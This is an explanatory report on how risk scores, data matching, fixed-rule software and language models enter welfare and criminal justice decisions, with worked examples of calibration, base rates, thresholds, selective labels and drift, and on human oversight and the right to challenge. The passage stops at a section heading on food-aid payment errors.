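# AI in welfare eligibility and criminal justice decisions: probabilistic outputs, human oversight and the right to challenge

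## Which systems are involved, and where do they enter a decision?

Welfare agencies and criminal courts make large numbers of individual decisions, such as whether a family qualifies for food assistance, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and whether a prisoner may ask for parole. Public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere now use software at many stages of these decisions. Some programs apply a written rule to the facts on file, and some compare one government database with another. Others estimate the probability of an event such as fraud or a new arrest. The newest programs write and summarise text.

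People often call all of these systems artificial intelligence (AI), although much of the technology is older and simpler than the name suggests. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, deliberately uses a broad definition that covers rule-based tools as well as machine learning, in which a program calculates from past cases how much weight to give each fact. One reason for this breadth is that the early risk assessment tools counted as AI when they were new, and later systems build on them.

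### A benefit claim, from application to debt recovery

Software may be involved in a claim before any official reads the application. Some American states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

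The agency then checks the applicant's identity, income and assets. For the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the federal food benefit), states consult employment databases, bank records and property records, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). For Medicaid, they use a federal data hub and their own wage records. In 2026 the federal agency in charge of Medicaid added Emmy, a tool that verifies income with the applicant's consent, according to the National Association of Medicaid Directors.

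At the award stage, the software calculates an entitlement and in some programmes also grants it. Automation has gone further with renewals than with new claims. In the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), 29 states reported that their systems handle more than half of data-based renewals automatically. Nearly half of states said they either cannot decide new applications automatically within 24 hours or do so for fewer than one in ten.

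An award can be reopened, as in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) re-examines existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, under a programme named Targeted Case Review. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. It gives an estimate of £9.5 billion for all benefit overpayments that year, which partly explains why agencies want help finding them.

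If the agency concludes that it paid someone too much, it calculates the debt and asks for the money back. The software mostly subtracts what the person was entitled to in each period from what she received. The result is only as accurate as the record of her circumstances in each period.

### A criminal case, from arrest to parole

Software can affect a criminal case before there is a suspect, since some police departments have used forecasts of where crime will occur to direct patrols. Records systems also alert officers to people the police have marked as dangerous. After an arrest, some departments now use AI tools to draft the incident report from body-camera audio, a practice that the Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence* pages describe as just beginning. Wroblewski (2026) writes in *AI in Criminal Justice* that prosecutors rely on AI software to manage the evidence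 they must disclose and to support charging decisions.

The judge's first major decision is whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. Many American courts receive a risk score at this stage. At sentencing, the judge may see another score from an instrument such as COMPAS or the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), though agencies use the LSI-R mainly to plan treatment and supervision.

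Prisons then classify the people sent to them. Classification affects safety, living conditions, access to services and preparation for release. In the federal system, a tool named PATTERN estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend and helps to determine which programmes he should take and whether he can earn a shorter sentence. Parole boards consult similar scores, and supervising officers may use another after release to decide how closely to watch someone. One person can thus receive four or five scores in a single case, and the same old convictions may count in each.

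### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A legislature or agency sets an income limit, and software compares the income on file with that limit. Automatic Medicaid renewal works largely this way. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an official with the rulebook could check it by hand.

Data matching compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both, or records that disagree. In SNAP, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse checks whether someone who claims in one state already receives the benefit in another. State workers must query it at each application and recertification, and whenever a household adds a member. USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that full national use would produce about 66 million queries a year and about 45,000 matches that states have to act on, or roughly one match for every 1,500 queries.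 A match does not end the benefit by itself. The state must verify the information and send the household a notice, and the household can respond.

Statistical and machine-learning systems produce a risk score, a number or band that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person or a claim. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, is a simple example. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Four of them count towards the risk of failing to appear in court, seven towards a new arrest and five towards a new violent arrest. The tool adds up the points for each outcome, then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the total for violence into a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

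The PSA's developers derived its points from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. They appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for relating several factors to a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

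Most court instruments resemble the PSA in this respect. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use around the world rest on classical statistics. Even COMPAS, whose owner publishes little about how it works, seems to approximate a weighted sum. They found only one tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. One reason they suggest is that courts give these tools a short list of simple facts, such as age and criminal history, which contain few hidden patterns for complex methods to find.

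The Department for Work and Pensions has a machine-learning classifier for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who need money before their first regular one. The classifier was trained on the outcomes of past requests. It produces a probability of fraud for each new request, according to the department's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

Language models are the fourth kind. They are trained on very large amounts of text and generate new text one piece at a time, selecting each piece as a likely continuation of what came before. A typical use is drafting police reports.

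Only the scoring systems are built to produce a probability, and even then the reader may not see it, because a PSA score of 4 is a point on a scale, not a percentage. Rules and matches produce statements that look like plain facts, such as that a household earns $1,900 a month or that a man already receives SNAP in Kansas, but these may contain hidden estimates. A match is an inference that two records concern the same person and that both are up to date. An income figure may be an average. If a woman earned $26,000 in a year by working half of it at $2,000 a fortnight, averaging over the full year gives her an income of $1,000 a fortnight, an amount she never received. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts from averages like this. Language models raise a similar problem, because a sentence the model has made up can read exactly like one it has copied correctly from the file.

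### From a probability to an action

A court either releases a defendant or holds him, and a welfare agency either pays a claim or sends it for checking. To use a probability such as "65% likely" in these decisions, somebody sets a threshold, the score at or above which the court or agency treats a case differently. A flag marks a case for review, either because its score reached the threshold or because its data did not match.

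Any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a flagged case in which the predicted outcome is absent, such as an honest claimant suspected of fraud or a defendant rated high risk who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a case the system did not flag although the outcome was present. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether violent crime deserves a lower threshold than other offences. They treat this as a choice about values that data cannot settle. How often a flag is right also depends on how common the outcome is.

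### Deciding, recommending, selecting

The same score can affect a person very differently depending on where in a decision an agency uses it. Warren and colleagues sort tools by the human role in the decision: full automation, automation that needs a person's approval before it takes effect, and analysis that a person merely takes into account. A slightly different classification helps for claimants and defendants, because some software selects which cases a person will examine without deciding them or advising on them.

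Software can sometimes settle a case by itself. Automatic Medicaid renewal does so in the claimant's favour; if the data cannot confirm eligibility, the state has to ask the claimant for information. In Louisiana, a risk score can settle a parole case against the prisoner. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the parole committee may release only prisoners whom a validated risk instrument has designated low risk. The state uses a score named TIGER. When ProPublica examined the law in 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would have been eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told its reporters that no other state uses scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically. A low rating is not enough for release, which also requires three years without a major disciplinary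 offence, completion of various programmes and a unanimous vote.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives judges a recommendation on pretrial release. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix linking PSA scores to release conditions, so two counties can attach different conditions to the same score. The judge weighs the recommendation with the other information in the case and can depart from it.

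The British advances model scores each request as it arrives and sends the high-risk ones to an official, who approves or declines them. The official does not see the score or learn that the model made the referral. DWP also sends the official other requests as a control group, partly to guard against the official's bias. DWP states in its record that the model makes no automated decisions. That is accurate for refusals, but it also mentions requests that are "approved automatically", so the model in effect helps to determine which requests are paid without an official's review.

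A good argument for selection by a model is that most claimants avoid a face-to-face appointment, which DWP previously required of every Universal Credit claimant before it would pay an advance. DWP also reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as the control group.

For the people selected, though, the burden starts before an official decides anything. Flagged requests that officials later approved took a median of one day longer to pay. Even a day can matter to people who asked for money because they cannot wait, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that DWP's fairness analysis found that the model referred claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals too often, and that these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence.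 DWP itself considers the concerns about unfair treatment minimal.

When a model's scores determine who is asked for documents, a claimant who is entitled to the money can be turned down because she cannot find one in time, while her neighbour, who is missing the same document but has a lower score, gets paid. The official may be judging the claimant's file correctly, and a review of the official's reasoning would not reveal the difference, because it arose earlier, in the choice of whom to ask. The official also cannot correct the model's false negatives, because those cases are never sent for review. An agency that checks one group more closely will tend to find more errors in that group, and if those findings are later used as training data, the next version of the model can reproduce the imbalance. A random control sample is a sensible protection against this, provided that somebody acts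 on the results.

Human oversight therefore has to mean that people have the power and practical ability to check, change or stop what an automated system does, including its choice of cases, and not just that a person is involved at the end of the process. Contestability means that the affected person can, in practice, learn the reasons for a decision, dispute them and have the decision corrected. A claimant refused an advance can appeal in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model's part in the refusal. The official was kept unaware of the model's part, so could not tell her about it.

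Nobody has a complete register of such systems. Brown University's *Benefits Decoded* project has set out to build a database of the algorithms American states use in their benefit programmes, largely through public records requests. Warren and colleagues describe the data on adoption in criminal justice as limited. The examples below are some of the publicly documented systems. In March 2026, USDA's *SNAP National Accuracy Clearinghouse (NAC)* page listed 15 states participating in the SNAP match and an October 2027 deadline for the rest.

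| Role | System in use in 2026 | Kind | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Automatic Medicaid renewal, many US states | Fixed rules applied to matched data | Coverage continues without a form |
| Decides, for refusals only | TIGER, Louisiana parole | Statistical score | A moderate or high rating bars parole |
| Recommends | Public Safety Assessment, US pretrial courts | Points scale | A judge sets release conditions |
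| Recommends, as a draft | Police report-writing tools, some US departments | Language model | An officer receives a draft report |
| Selects | Universal Credit advances model, UK | Machine-learning score | An official reviews the flagged request before payment |
| Selects | National Accuracy Clearinghouse, 15 US states | Data matching | A state worker verifies the match and notifies the household |

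## What does a risk score say about one person?

Analysts build a risk score from records of past cases. Suppose a court wants to estimate the chance that a released defendant will be arrested again before trial. Analysts collect the records of 50,000 people whom judges released in earlier years. Each record includes facts known on the day of release, such as age and earlier convictions, and whether the police arrested the person again before trial.

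A computer then searches for the weights that bring the model's estimates closest to the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, each fact raises or lowers a total, and a fixed formula converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The analysts test the model on records they kept out of the search, because weights can fit old cases closely by reflecting coincidences in them. For a new defendant, the software applies the same weights to his facts and produces a number such as 0.30.

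The 30% means that the police rearrested about 30 in every 100 people in the records with similar totals. The court applies the figure to this defendant because he resembles those people in the facts on file, but it learns nothing from the figure about his plans. If he started a job last week while another man with the same score lost his home, and the model uses neither fact, both men get 30%. His case alone can't prove the figure wrong, whether or not he is arrested again, so testing it requires many cases.

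*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) describes risk estimates as "individualized" rather than individual, because they use the person's characteristics but people who share those characteristics may still have different underlying risks. A larger sample gives a more exact rate for the group, but it does not show how widely the members' risks vary around that rate.

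The figure also depends on which characteristics the analysts chose. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates this with a man named Sam and the chance that he will die within twelve months. Sam belongs to many groups with different death rates, and the statistics don't determine which group is the right one, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Similarly, a 22-year-old defendant with no convictions might belong to an age group with a 35% rearrest rate and to a group of first-time defendants with a 15% rate, and both rates can be correct. Adding more facts narrows the group but leaves fewer past cases to count.

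Medicine often has several risk calculators for the same disease, and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid methods can give very different results for the same patient. It questions whether the patient has a single true risk. Even so, *On Individual Risk* describes frequencies among people "like Sam" as "extremely helpful and informative" in practice. A score is evidence about a person, as age is evidence about health, and other facts in the file can outweigh it.

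### Calibration, AUC and precision

A model is well calibrated if its percentages match actual outcomes. For example, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% should have the outcome. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and it changes with the score threshold for flagging.

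A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the police rearrest 20% of released defendants, a model that gives every defendant a 20% risk has perfect calibration, but its AUC is 0.5 because it does not rank any defendant above another. Halving every percentage from a model with good calibration and a high AUC leaves the AUC unchanged, because the defendants stay in the same order, but every percentage is then half what it should be.

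A respectable AUC does not guarantee good precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives approximate figures for a model with an AUC of about 0.70. When half of all cases have the outcome, about 70% of the model's flags are correct. At a base rate of 10%, about 25% are correct, and at a base rate of 3%, only about 10% are, even though the model ranks people equally well in all three settings.

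Most validation studies of court tools report an AUC, but very few report any measure of calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A judge who reads "30%" needs to know whether the predicted event happens for 30% of people with that score, and an AUC does not measure this.

Good calibration overall can also hide errors within groups. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk score to a thousand people, half from one group and half from another. If the true rates are 5% and 15%, the score is correct on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, note that developers rarely check calibration for the whole population, let alone within groups. Even calibration within every group does not settle whether the model is fair, because it can conflict with equal error rates.

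If the percentages are wrong, analysts can recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match observed frequencies. Standard methods stretch or compress the scale but keep people in the same order. Pollanen proves that a strictly order-preserving adjustment leaves the trade-off between right and wrong flags unchanged at every corresponding threshold. Recalibration can therefore correct a score of 60% to 12%, but it cannot make the model better at distinguishing people who will offend from people who will not.

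### Why most flags can be wrong

When an outcome is rare, nearly all cases lack it, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. For example, a hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
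| Honest claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,200 | 88,800 | 100,000 |

The model flags 11,200 claims, of which 1,400 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. Its precision is therefore 12.5%, which means it flags seven honest claims for every fraudulent one.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages alone. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", it reads:

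P(fraud | flag) = P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) ÷ [P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) + P(flag | honest) × P(honest)]

= (0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98)

= 0.014 ÷ 0.112 = 0.125

People often confuse the two conditional probabilities in this formula. The chance of a flag given fraud is 70%, and the chance of fraud given a flag is 12.5%. An official who hears that the system "catches 70% of fraud" could easily assume that a flagged claimant has probably committed fraud, when seven out of eight flagged claimants are honest.

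The flag is still informative, because a flagged claim has a 12.5% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2% for all claims and about 0.7% for claims without a flag. An agency deciding which files to open will do much better with this model than by picking files at random, but a 12.5% chance of fraud is poor grounds for accusing someone.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a model classifies correctly, does not help here. The invented model gets 89.6% of claims right, but a model that never flagged anything would get 98% right and find no fraud. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is more than 95% accurate.

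Pollanen expresses the problem through the likelihood ratio, the rate at which a tool flags people with the outcome divided by the rate at which it flags people without it. In the invented example, the ratio is 70% divided by 10%, or 7. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The flag multiplies these odds by 7, raising them to 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the ratio would have to be 49. To reach that while still catching 70% of fraud, the agency would have to cut false alarms from 10% of honest claims to about 1.4%.

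Pollanen examines violent rearrest before trial, which happens in roughly 2% to 5% of cases in most American jurisdictions. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. The problem is much smaller for rearrest of any kind, which has base rates of 20% to 30%. At a base rate of 20%, the invented model's ratio of 7 would give a precision of about 64%. A court therefore cannot judge how much weight a "risk" label deserves unless it knows which outcome the label refers to.

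### When is a probability high enough to act on?

The answer depends on what the action does to people when the flag is wrong, and on what happens when the agency fails to act. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and p for the probability that the outcome is present. If the agency acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

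p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an agency is considering whether to stop a family's payments, and it judges that cutting off an honest family does four times as much harm as paying a fraudulent claim for another month. The threshold is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. Now suppose the agency is only considering a letter that asks for a payslip. An honest claimant can usually answer it with little trouble, while a fraud that the payslip would have exposed may run for months. If missing the fraud does four times as much harm as sending the letter to an honest claimant, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. A score of 0.4 therefore justifies sending the letter but not stopping the payments.

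The 11,200 flags in the earlier example have an average probability of 12.5%, which is too low to justify even the letter if the two errors are weighed as above. Acting on all of them would make sense only if a missed fraud were more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. The agency could still write to the claimants with the highest scores if those scores do exceed 0.2.

The same formula can be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is treated than the other. American federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness before a court detains a defendant on that ground. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put this standard at about 75% on average. In the formula, 0.75 corresponds to treating a wrongful detention as three times as bad as a wrongful release. Pollanen offers such percentages as analogies, since dangerousness is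 not usually expressed as an explicit probability at detention hearings.

People find it hard to agree on how much weight to give each kind of error because the errors harm different people. The agency loses money when it misses a fraud, while a false accusation can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. If officials count only the losses to their own budget, the formula will give them a threshold that is too low. The formula also assumes that the score is well calibrated and that the action works. A well-calibrated estimate of the chance that a man will miss his court date does not show whether to jail him, send him a text message or give him a lift to the courthouse.

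### Ranking cases for a limited number of places

Many agencies decide which claims to review based on how many their staff can handle, rather than on the consequences of errors. If an office can check 500 claims a week, it ranks the week's claims by score and reviews the top 500. The lowest score that leads to a review then depends on the other claims made that week. The same claim, with a score of 0.35, may get a review in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

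Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model how this affects people near the cutoff. In their model, an agency with a fixed budget serves the highest-ranked category first, then the next, until the money runs out partway through a category. Each extra person in a higher category leaves one fewer place for people at the cutoff and doesn't affect those at the top. Their examples concern scarce help such as housing, where a high rank is an advantage, but the same arithmetic applies in fraud control, where a high rank is a burden.

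Ranking only requires putting cases in the right order, so poor calibration does less damage than it does under a fixed threshold. But the office fills every review place, so it still asks 500 people for documents in a week with almost no fraud. A sensible compromise is to review the highest-ranked cases only down to the cost-based threshold, and to leave places empty when too few cases reach it.

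An agency can spend money on a better predictive model or on more places in its programme. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two by the share of people in greatest need whom a programme reaches. In the paper's mathematical model, a small increase in capacity usually raises that share more than an equally small improvement in prediction, except where the predictive model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. By the paper's estimate, most current systems explain about 20%. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern when the aim was to identify people likely to become long-term unemployed. The choice still depends on what each improvement costs.

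Their calculation treats false positives as harmless, which is reasonable when the result is an offer of job counselling. That assumption does not hold for fraud checks, where each additional person selected may be an honest claimant put under investigation.

### What the records leave out

The arithmetic so far has treated the outcome as known, but "fraud" and "reoffending" in the data are labels, the recorded outcomes that analysts train the model to predict. Nobody can observe all offending, so developers of court tools use rearrest, reconviction or a return to prison, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains. These records omit some people who offend without being caught, and arrest records include some people who did nothing.

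Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but the police arrest half of those offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate defendants in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they reoffend at the same rate. Testing the model against more arrest records will not expose the mistake, because those records reflect the same difference in policing.

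Welfare data have a similar weakness. A recorded fraud is usually an investigator's conclusion, and the investigator may have taken a mistake for a lie. The records also omit undetected fraud. The gap between the label and what it stands for can be wider still when the label is one of the agency's own actions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that is meant to identify children at risk of maltreatment but predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals to the authorities within two years.

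Unequal policing can distort the inputs as well as the labels. Pollanen gives an example in which two groups have the same 3% rate of violent rearrest. A tool counts ten kinds of mark on a person's record, such as earlier arrests. Among people who will not be rearrested for violence, each mark appears on 15% of records in one group and 35% in the more heavily policed group. In both groups, the tool flags 62% of the people who will be rearrested for violence. But 64% of the people it flags in the first group will be rearrested for violence, compared with 11% in the second. These figures come from assumed numbers, not measurements of a real tool. The example also assumes that heavier policing adds no marks to the records of people who will be rearrested. Relaxing that assumption slightly narrows the gap from about sixfold to about fivefold.

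#### Outcomes that nobody sees

No one learns whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence if released, or whether a claim that an agency never investigated was fraudulent. Earlier decisions therefore determine which outcomes the data contain, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from fields including child welfare assessment, financial auditing and medical testing.

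Suppose judges detain the young men who make threats in the courtroom, but the court database doesn't record threats. The young men they release will be calmer than young men in general, so a model fitted to the released group will underestimate the risk of the next young man who makes a threat.

Statisticians can correct an unrepresentative sample, mostly by giving more weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often fail here, even when the database holds everything the judge knew. They can fail, for example, when judges detain everyone of a certain kind, because the data then contain no released person of that kind to give more weight to.

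Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can observe what those defendants do after release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how two earlier research teams used these differences to compare algorithms with judges. The method provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain.

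This objection also applies to Pollanen's argument about violent rearrest. The low base rates come from released defendants, and the people in jail may be more dangerous. If so, a "high risk" flag would be right more often than the calculation suggests. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16, well above what current tools seem to achieve. Pollanen also cites research in which releasing marginal defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. That evidence is weaker than the arithmetic because marginal defendants are those on whom judges disagree, so it is little guide to the people almost any judge would hold.

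Welfare agencies can fill this gap in their data with a random control sample, but courts cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to do the same.

#### Drift

A model fitted to past cases can also go out of date because of drift, which is a later change in the people it scores, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how the facts relate to the outcome. A new benefit rule or a new method of fraud can cause drift, and so can the model itself if people change their behaviour in response.

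Suppose the fraud rate in the invented agency falls from 2% to 0.2%, while the model still flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. It now makes 140 correct flags and 9,980 wrong ones, so precision falls from 12.5% to about 1.4%. The total number of flags drops only from 11,200 to 10,120, so a manager who watches the workload would notice little change.

Moving a tool to a new place has much the same effect. Wang and colleagues report that in some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind the tool. Thresholds based on the original data then overstate the danger. Agencies often lack the data or staff to build their own model, but Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that buyers cannot rely on performance figures from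 elsewhere. For example, the vendor of a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside study found 0.63.

### Should governments use such predictions at all?

Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering will not remove many of these problems because they are inherent in the method. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and tested each against seven objections.

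Three of the objections concern poor labels, drift and the limited predictability of human lives. A fourth is that an accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision. For example, extra tutoring will not keep a student in school if she is likely to leave because her family is moving away. Setting high bail because a defendant looks risky can make reoffending more likely. The remaining objections concern unequal errors between groups, people who learn to game the score, and the cost of a proper appeals process, which reduces the savings that justified automation.

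They found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. But much of that evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar applications, and the eight systems are prominent ones, not a random sample. The findings are therefore a better reason to require proof that such a system works than to conclude that every one fails.

Wang and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that a system's developers and users should have to show that it does no harm, rather than leaving critics to prove that it does, as they have had to so far. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they wrote instead that the concerns they raise cause it to fail "on its own terms", meaning by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers advertise.

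Their definition does not cover every system used in welfare and criminal justice. It excludes software that applies fixed eligibility rules. It fits fraud scores only loosely, because they estimate whether something is true of a claim now, which an investigator can sometimes check. The objections about labels and drift still apply to fraud scores.

Without a risk score, officials still have to make predictions. A judge must guess who will come back to court, and a fraud officer must choose which files to open. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased. Pollanen's arithmetic limits any method of sorting people, so it applies to a judge's intuition as much as to software. Sargeant and colleagues add that a person who takes over an uncertain case has no more information about the future than the model has. A score at least gives researchers a number to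 compare later with what happened, which a hunch does not.

The reply shows that a model's errors alone are not a reason to abandon it. An agency that gave up a model with 12.5% precision might end up with officials who are right 8% of the time. But the reply does not show that the model is better than the officials, which someone has to measure in each setting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between algorithms and people have had mixed results and are hard to do fairly.

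There is also a deeper disagreement about what kind of problem these decisions are. Some supporters of prediction compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no policy problem like this. Detention, for example, can make a defendant lose his job and home, and may change the risk the court was trying to predict.

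They also point to alternatives that don't require forecasts about individuals. An agency can set priorities using categories it has debated in public. It can hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this would suit bail. Courts can help people attend hearings instead of predicting who will miss them. The reply is therefore strong at a bail hearing, where American judges typically have to weigh the risk of flight and new crime whatever tools they have. It is weaker in welfare, where an agency can check claims at random or verify the disputed fact.

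Narayanan (2025), one of the four authors, has since argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that a model's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers should study the whole system of decisions, including explanations and appeals. On that view, a flag that is right one time in eight may be acceptable if it leads to a quick question that the claimant can answer while her payments continue, but it would be indefensible as a reason to stop them before asking.

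## How does a score become a routine part of an agency's or court's work?

A flagged claimant may get a quick question or a stopped payment, depending on what the agency does with the model's score. Staff and software usually simplify the score several times before anyone acts on it, and each time they discard some of the information about its uncertainty.

### From a probability to a record

In an invented example, a model gives Dana's claim a score of 0.32 because 27 of 84 similar claims in the agency's records were fraudulent. With a sample this small, the true rate among claims like hers could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 42%.

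Dana's caseworker never sees these numbers. The agency labels every score of 0.30 or more "high risk" because a label is quicker to read than a decimal. Her claim therefore looks the same on the screen as one that scored 0.85, and the caseworker cannot tell that it barely reached the threshold. The developer could easily restore this information by printing the observed fraud rate for each band and marking the borderline cases. Courts have the same problem when a judge receives a PSA score of 4 without the share of defendants with that score who later missed a hearing.

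The office then sorts its high-risk claims by score and starts at the top. Dana's is number 410 of the 500 that staff will review that week. Her rank shows only that the model scored some claims above hers and others below. To estimate how likely fraud is at each rank, the head of the review team could track what share of reviews in each part of the queue find it. If only one in four reviews around number 400 finds fraud, staff should know that before they open her file.

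Next, a standing rule suspends payment on any high-risk claim until the claimant proves her income. The payment system can only mark a claim as active or suspended, so a claimant who is probably honest receives no money. Her caseworker could prevent this by checking her wage record first, but only if the agency gives caseworkers the time to check and the authority to lift a suspension. A release matrix similarly sets a default in court, so a judge who disagrees with its recommendation has to depart from a default that did not exist before the court adopted the tool.

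Suppose the agency's letter goes to Dana's old address. She does not reply, and after ten days the software closes her claim. A housing office that later checks the benefits database finds a claim closed after a fraud review. The entry does not show that the review began with a one-in-three estimate, or that nobody examined her income. Only the agency that created the entry still has that information. The agency could mark the closure as unverified, give the reason and date, and notify the offices that have read the entry if the entry later changes.

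Officials can also forget how much human judgment went into an output. *Bureaucracy*, an essay in Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (Raso and Adelmant, 2024), gives the example of border officials who may treat fingerprint and scanning tools as sources of evidence, although the officials and the tools together determine which scans are acceptable. Similarly, welfare software may calculate a benefit and write the decision letter, but the result depends on how a caseworker described the claimant's situation. A colleague who later reads the letter sees the amount and has no reason to suspect that the caseworker made a doubtful choice between two menu options.

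### Backlogs and staff shortages

Agencies often turn to automation because they have more cases than their staff can handle. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some American states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims during the pandemic. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but staffing grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money, which put states under pressure to pay faster. They were also under pressure to check claims more carefully, because an estimated $100 billion, about 11% of the benefits paid during the pandemic, went to fraudulent claims.

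Federal rules require civil servants hired on merit to decide who qualifies for benefits, and set deadlines for those decisions. A state with too few staff may have to break one rule to obey the other, and Ho and colleagues find the rules unclear about how much of the work software may do. States have experimented with software anyway. One agency claims that its AI system learned the state's eligibility rules on its own and cleared a massive backlog in a month, but such experiments have received little independent scrutiny.

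The federal government has also cut its workforce, by 59,000 jobs as of June 2025, according to an NPR report that Ho and colleagues cite. They say the government deploys untested AI to fill the gaps. The workload will grow in 2027, when SNAP and Medicaid will apply stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often. A policy analyst told Axios that some of those checks are going to AI instead of government workers.

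### The price of an incorrect food-aid payment

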